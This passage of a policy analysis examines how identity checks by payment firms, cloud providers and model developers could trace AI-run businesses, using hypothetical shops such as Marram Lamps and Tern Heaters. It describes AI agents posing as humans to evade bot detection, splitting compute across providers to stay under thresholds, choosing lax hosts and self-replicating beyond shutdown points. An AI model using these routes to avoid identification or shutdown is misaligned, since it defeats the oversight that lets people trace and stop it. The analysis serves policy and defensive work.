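A business can often decline to identify its agent. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps limiting how many requests those agents can make. This was a reasonable way to protect privacy and avoid excluding people who run their own agents, but it may do no more than slow down a firm that wants to avoid identification.

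An agent can also pretend to be a human customer. South notes that agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing like a person bypass controls designed for software. Shops try to detect these agents, but the agents are getting better at avoiding detection, and a shop that blocks too aggressively will turn away real customers. Forestell reported that malicious transactions started by bots had risen 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. Those figures include older kinds of fraud, so they don't measure how many AI agents are evading the checks.

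Agents that have credentials can lend them to others. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a teenager, where the shop checks a genuine ID but the drink still reaches someone who couldn't have bought it. They suggest that owners might hesitate to lend an ID because a borrower could ruin its reputation. That could deter an owner whose business depends on one agent's reputation, but it would do little to deter someone with a thousand disposable agents.

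Credentials can also be stolen, and cancelling one may not work quickly. An agent may pass part of its authority to a second agent, which passes some of that to a third. South calls cancellation along such a chain a "largely unsolved" problem, because some tokens can be passed on without contacting whoever issued them. One remedy is to limit how many times a credential can be used. If Avocet's credential allows ten orders of up to £200 each, a thief can spend at most £2,000, even if the cancellation never arrives. But a ten-order limit would be awkward for a shop whose agent places hundreds of orders a day.

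The hardest case for an investigator is an agent whose credentials are all valid. Marram's agent could have a registered key, a genuine company card and a signed instruction that it wrote on the company's behalf. It would pass every check made in Priya's purchase, but an investigator could trace the agent only as far as Marram.

Firms like Marram might be especially keen to have credentials, because a customer who sees one is less likely to ask who runs the business. Website privacy seals are a precedent. Chan and colleagues (2025) cite a study of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, in which certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Payment firms have more to lose from bad customers than TRUSTe did, so their checks should be stricter, but they could still attract untrustworthy applicants.

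### Can a business avoid everyone who checks?

Almost every business must eventually deal with a bank, supplier or customer that wants to check its identity. Even if each check is weak, a firm would have to get past all of them for as long as it traded.

This is fairly convincing for a firm like Tern Heaters. It needs someone to make heaters and someone to ship them, and most of its customers want to pay by card. To accept cards, it needs an account with a payment firm, which will ask who owns the company. Know-your-agent schemes mostly cover agents that buy, so this older check on sellers may matter more for an AI-run shop. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that payment firms have dropped for reasons such as fraud, and the list includes the owners' names. Payment firms consult it before taking on a new shop, so a dishonest operator whose last shop was listed needs a new nominee as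 well as a new company name.

Cards also help victims get their money back without anyone having to find the seller. If the woman in Leeds paid more than £100 for her heater by credit card, British law would generally let her claim from the card company. Card companies can often recover refunds from the shop's payment firm. Because the payment firm loses money if the shop can't pay, it often holds back part of a risky shop's takings. That money remains available even if the shop's founder is dead and its agent has emptied its other accounts.

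The reply is much less convincing for a business that sells only digital services. An agent could write reports for other agents, take payment in stablecoins and spend the coins on data and rented servers, so it might never need ordinary money. For now, few suppliers accept stablecoins, which probably limits such businesses more than any identity check does, but protocols such as x402 are designed to change that. Server rental companies could still check their customers' identities.

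A fraud that lasts a weekend may be over before a supplier notices or a payment firm reviews the account. Holding back the first month's takings would deter such frauds better than a more advanced credential, but it would also hurt honest new shops that need the cash.

Even a business that needs a bank can use a nominee to answer the bank's usual questions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would add a question to its know-your-agent checks about who can pause the agent, cancel its authority or put things right when something goes wrong. A payment firm could ask this before it opens an account. The firm could also require the person named to hold a separate key that blocks payments without the agent's help, and test the key periodically.

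## Identity checks by cloud providers

An AI-run business that takes only stablecoins can avoid banks and card networks, but its agent still has to run on a server, and usually relies on an AI model that runs on much larger machines. Most businesses rent both from cloud providers. These providers could ask who each customer is, much as banks do, and unlike banks they could also switch the agent off.

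### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the fullest plan for identity checks by cloud providers. It proposes that the US government require firms that sell very large amounts of computing power to verify their customers. The plan was meant to address a gap in American export controls, not to identify AI-run businesses. The controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and nobody had to check who was renting.

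Under the proposal, a customer would give the provider its incorporation papers, registered address and lists of its directors and senior managers. It would also give the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. The provider would check these details against government registers and ask what the customer planned to use the computing power for.

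A customer would have to pass identity checks before the total number of calculations used by its project reached a threshold. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A provider would get warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached it without passing the checks.

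Providers would keep records on all of these customers but report only "high-risk" ones to the government. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. A customer might count as high-risk if it was on a sanctions list, had strong ties to a country of concern, or couldn't show where its money came from. The government could then order the provider to stop serving that customer.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI agent trying to obtain computing power for itself, and recommend that providers verify that customers are legitimate legal entities. This would stop an agent with no company, but not Marram Lamps, the shop whose ownership chain ends in software, because Marram is properly registered. The beneficial ownership check is the better safeguard, since Marram would have nobody to list. But the Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States from the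 new ownership disclosure rules, which Egan and Heim hoped would help expose shell companies. They also suggest government spot checks, which are practical for a handful of giant customers but not for every small business that rents a server.

### The American rule for foreign customers

The US government had already started on a broader scheme. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who used American servers. The department consulted the public that September but did not publish a draft until January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft also covered an order on AI that President Biden had issued in the meantime.

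The law firm Blank Rome divides the proposal into three parts. Cloud providers and their foreign resellers would run a written programme for identifying customers. They would report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could also restrict or forbid service to particular foreign customers or countries. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have to report training that it knew was happening or knew was highly probable, so deliberately not looking would be no defence.

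For AI-run businesses, the identification programme would have mattered much more than the reports on AI training, because it had no computing threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal covered services that let a customer run software that is "not predefined". A foreign shop that rented one cheap server would therefore have had to identify itself. It is less clear what a provider would have had to do about Marram Group, an American company with no owner of any nationality.

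The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure firms, had "grave concerns" that the proposal would harm companies and privacy-conscious users. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank, supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* compared the measures to financial regulation, partly because the government would review each provider's compliance programme.

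The objection about cost is fairly strong. A bank can spread the cost of a check over an account that lasts for years, but a cloud customer may rent a server for only an afternoon. If a check cost $10 and the server $5 a month, the check would use up two months' revenue. Egan and Heim's scheme would cost far less in total because it would cover so few customers.

Privacy seems easier to deal with. People who only wanted a small website would have to trust a hosting firm with identity documents that hackers might steal. But a provider could accept proof that someone else had verified the customer's identity, without learning the customer's name, as marketplaces can in China's system for agents. The provider would then depend on the authorities to trace a bad customer.

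The proposal seems to have stalled. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By early December 2026, the Commerce Department had apparently neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks are based on Trump's own 2021 order.

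### The November 2026 export rule

A narrower rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had not treated renting out computing power as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore use, in a third country, chips that it could not have bought. The new rule is meant to close this route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

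Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that these are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

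The rule gives data centres a reason to find out where a large customer's ultimate parent is based, but not which human controls it. Marram's ultimate parent is an American company, so the rule would not apply to Marram however much computing power it rented. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change. It does not replace the 2024 proposal, and it will not noticeably affect most cloud customers.

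### Obligations elsewhere

India already has rules closer to the 2024 proposal, and they cover domestic customers too. In 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres and cloud providers to record customers' verified names, addresses and contact numbers, their reasons for renting, and their "ownership pattern". Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. In China, the main cloud providers verify a customer's identity before renting out a server on the mainland, as part of the country's wider real-name system. In both countries, the checks apply even to customers who use little computing power.

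The European Union has no equivalent general duty for cloud providers, and Britain doesn't seem to have one either. The EU AI Act sets a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the duties it triggers fall on the model's developer, not the firm that rents out the chips. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect and check traders' details, which could identify an AI-run shop that sells through a marketplace, but not one that sells only through its own website.

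These differences let an agent avoid checks easily. If the Singapore hosting company cut off Tern Heaters, the heater seller whose founder died, the seller's agent could compare the sign-up pages of hundreds of providers and choose one that asked only for an email address and a cryptocurrency payment.

Egan and Heim wanted an international body to set common standards, as the FATF does for banks. Governments currently seem more focused on disputing whose cloud companies to use. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reports that the US secretary of state has told diplomats to challenge foreign rules that could cost American technology firms contracts. That dispute probably makes a common standard harder to negotiate, even though it isn't about identity checks.

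An investigator also needs the provider to hand over its records. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the server is abroad. Under a separate agreement, British authorities can request data directly from American providers in cases of serious crime. If Tern's hosting company in Singapore were American, British police might get its logs without going through Singapore, though one melted plug in Leeds would probably not count as serious crime.

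### Why a threshold misses a shop

Biden's order set its main reporting threshold for AI training at 10²⁶ operations. An AI model processes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. A large model might use about 10¹² operations per token. Suppose Marram's agent reads and writes a billion tokens a month, which is a lot for a lamp shop:

- 10⁹ tokens × 10¹² operations per token = 10²¹ operations
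- 10²⁶ ÷ 10²¹ = 100,000

Marram would take 100,000 months, or more than 8,000 years, to reach the threshold. Even a large group of shops would stay below it for years, as the table shows.

| Activity | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One shop for a month | 10²¹ | 0.001% |
| A thousand shops for a month | 10²⁴ | 1% |
| A thousand shops for a year | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 12% |
| Training a model at the threshold | 10²⁶ | 100% |

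Egan and Heim's starting threshold was lower, because GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A thousand shops would trigger its 50% warning after about ten months, but only if the provider treated them as one customer. A single shop would take more than 800 years. A single shop would also fall below the threshold in the November export rule. If a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip could do Marram's monthly total in about 29 days. Roughly 760 such shops together could stay within the rule's threshold, even if all of them had Chinese parent companies.

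Egan and Heim explicitly leave out inference, which means running a model after its training, and they chose a high threshold to avoid burdening ordinary customers. Lowering the threshold would not work well. A threshold of 10²¹ operations would catch Marram after a month, but it would also catch any other business that used AI as heavily. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that much use would come to $5,000.

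A shop could also divide its work among several providers. Egan and Heim call this "structuring", after the bank customers who split up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. They expect it to be awkward for AI training, because developers want thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them. A shop doesn't have this problem, because one provider's model can answer customers while another's orders stock.

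Checking customers when they open an account, as India does, makes more sense for a trading agent. Egan and Heim mention a combined scheme, with light checks on every customer and full checks on the largest. The light checks would account for nearly all the AI-run businesses that the scheme identified.

### Resellers and programming interfaces

Even a provider that checks every customer may not know that a particular agent exists. Suppose Marram's agent runs on a small rented server and sends its questions to an AI model through an API, which lets one program use another over the internet. Marram buys this access from a reseller. The reseller pays the model's developer, which rents its chips from a large cloud provider.

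| Firm | What it can see | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Server host | Marram's account, payments and network traffic | What the agent is doing |
| Reseller | Marram's account and how much it uses the model | Who controls Marram |
| Model developer | The text the agent sends and receives | Which of the reseller's customers sent it |
| Large cloud provider | How many chip-hours the developer uses | That Marram exists |

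The large cloud provider, the kind of firm Egan and Heim's scheme centres on, knows the least about who the customer is. An investigator who started with the model developer would have to go through the reseller, and would get a name only if the reseller had kept proper records and a court could compel it to hand them over.

The 2024 proposal would have helped with resellers of servers, since it extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. It may not have covered resellers of model access, because a customer who sends questions to somebody else's model is arguably using predefined software, which the proposal excluded.

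A verified account doesn't always reveal who set up the agent, either. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now contain AI agents that nobody in charge has approved. An employee could run a trading agent on her employer's cloud account without the directors' knowledge, and the provider would correctly identify the company as the account holder.

### Account checks by model developers

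Model developers can see more of what an agent does than cloud providers can, because the agent's instructions and decisions pass through the developers' systems. If Marram's agent kept promising lamps that it didn't have, the developer's records would contain those promises. But developers can't read every record, and most customers would object if they tried.

Some developers also check who their customers are. In 2025 OpenAI began to require identity documents from organisations that wanted API access to some of its most advanced models. One person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so verifying a thousand accounts within 90 days would have required a thousand people. This would make a large group of AI-run companies much more expensive to set up, but a nominee could still verify a single company. In the same year, Anthropic announced that it would not serve companies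 more than half owned by firms from places such as China. To enforce that rule, it needs some information about a customer's owners, which many company registers do not require.

These checks are mostly the developers' own policies, and developers can relax them. An agent that one developer rejects can also try another.

Developers can stop agents more easily than they can identify them. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after an American export control order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Any shop, honest or not, whose agent depended on one of them would have had to find another model. Closing one account is fairer, but someone first has to work out which account belongs to the agent. If the agent buys access through a reseller, the developer may have to either cut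 off all of the reseller's customers or trust the reseller to find the right one.

### Uncooperative providers and private machines

Some hosting firms attract customers by ignoring complaints, often from countries that rarely help foreign police. A government can respond by acting against the provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Final Determination* (2026) bars RETN, a network operator, from providing cloud, data-centre and internet connection services in the United States or to Americans from 1 January 2027, but does not stop it from serving customers elsewhere. The bureau acted over security risks, not customer checks, but it could presumably use similar powers against a provider that sheltered criminals. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could also withhold chips from countries and companies that refuse to cooperate. That would put pressure on a provider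 that trains large models, but little on one that rents ordinary servers to web shops.

A business can also operate without a cloud provider. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can use one at home. There is no account to check or close, and the developer can't recall the copies. These models have often been less capable than the best closed ones, but a business such as a lamp shop may not need the most capable model.

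Investigators may still be able to trace an agent that runs on private hardware, because the computer needs electricity and an internet connection, and both accounts are usually in somebody's name. If the police learn the computer's internet address, they can ask the internet company for the subscriber's name, although the agent could hide the address by sending its traffic through other servers. If Tern's agent ran on a computer in the dead founder's spare room, whoever cleared the house could stop the agent by unplugging the computer.

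Identity checks would no longer be enough if an agent could spread. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn that small AI models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves outside data centres, where there would be no central point at which to shut them down. A cloud provider would then have no customer to identify, and investigators would have to rely on the agent's suppliers, its buyers and whoever handled its money.
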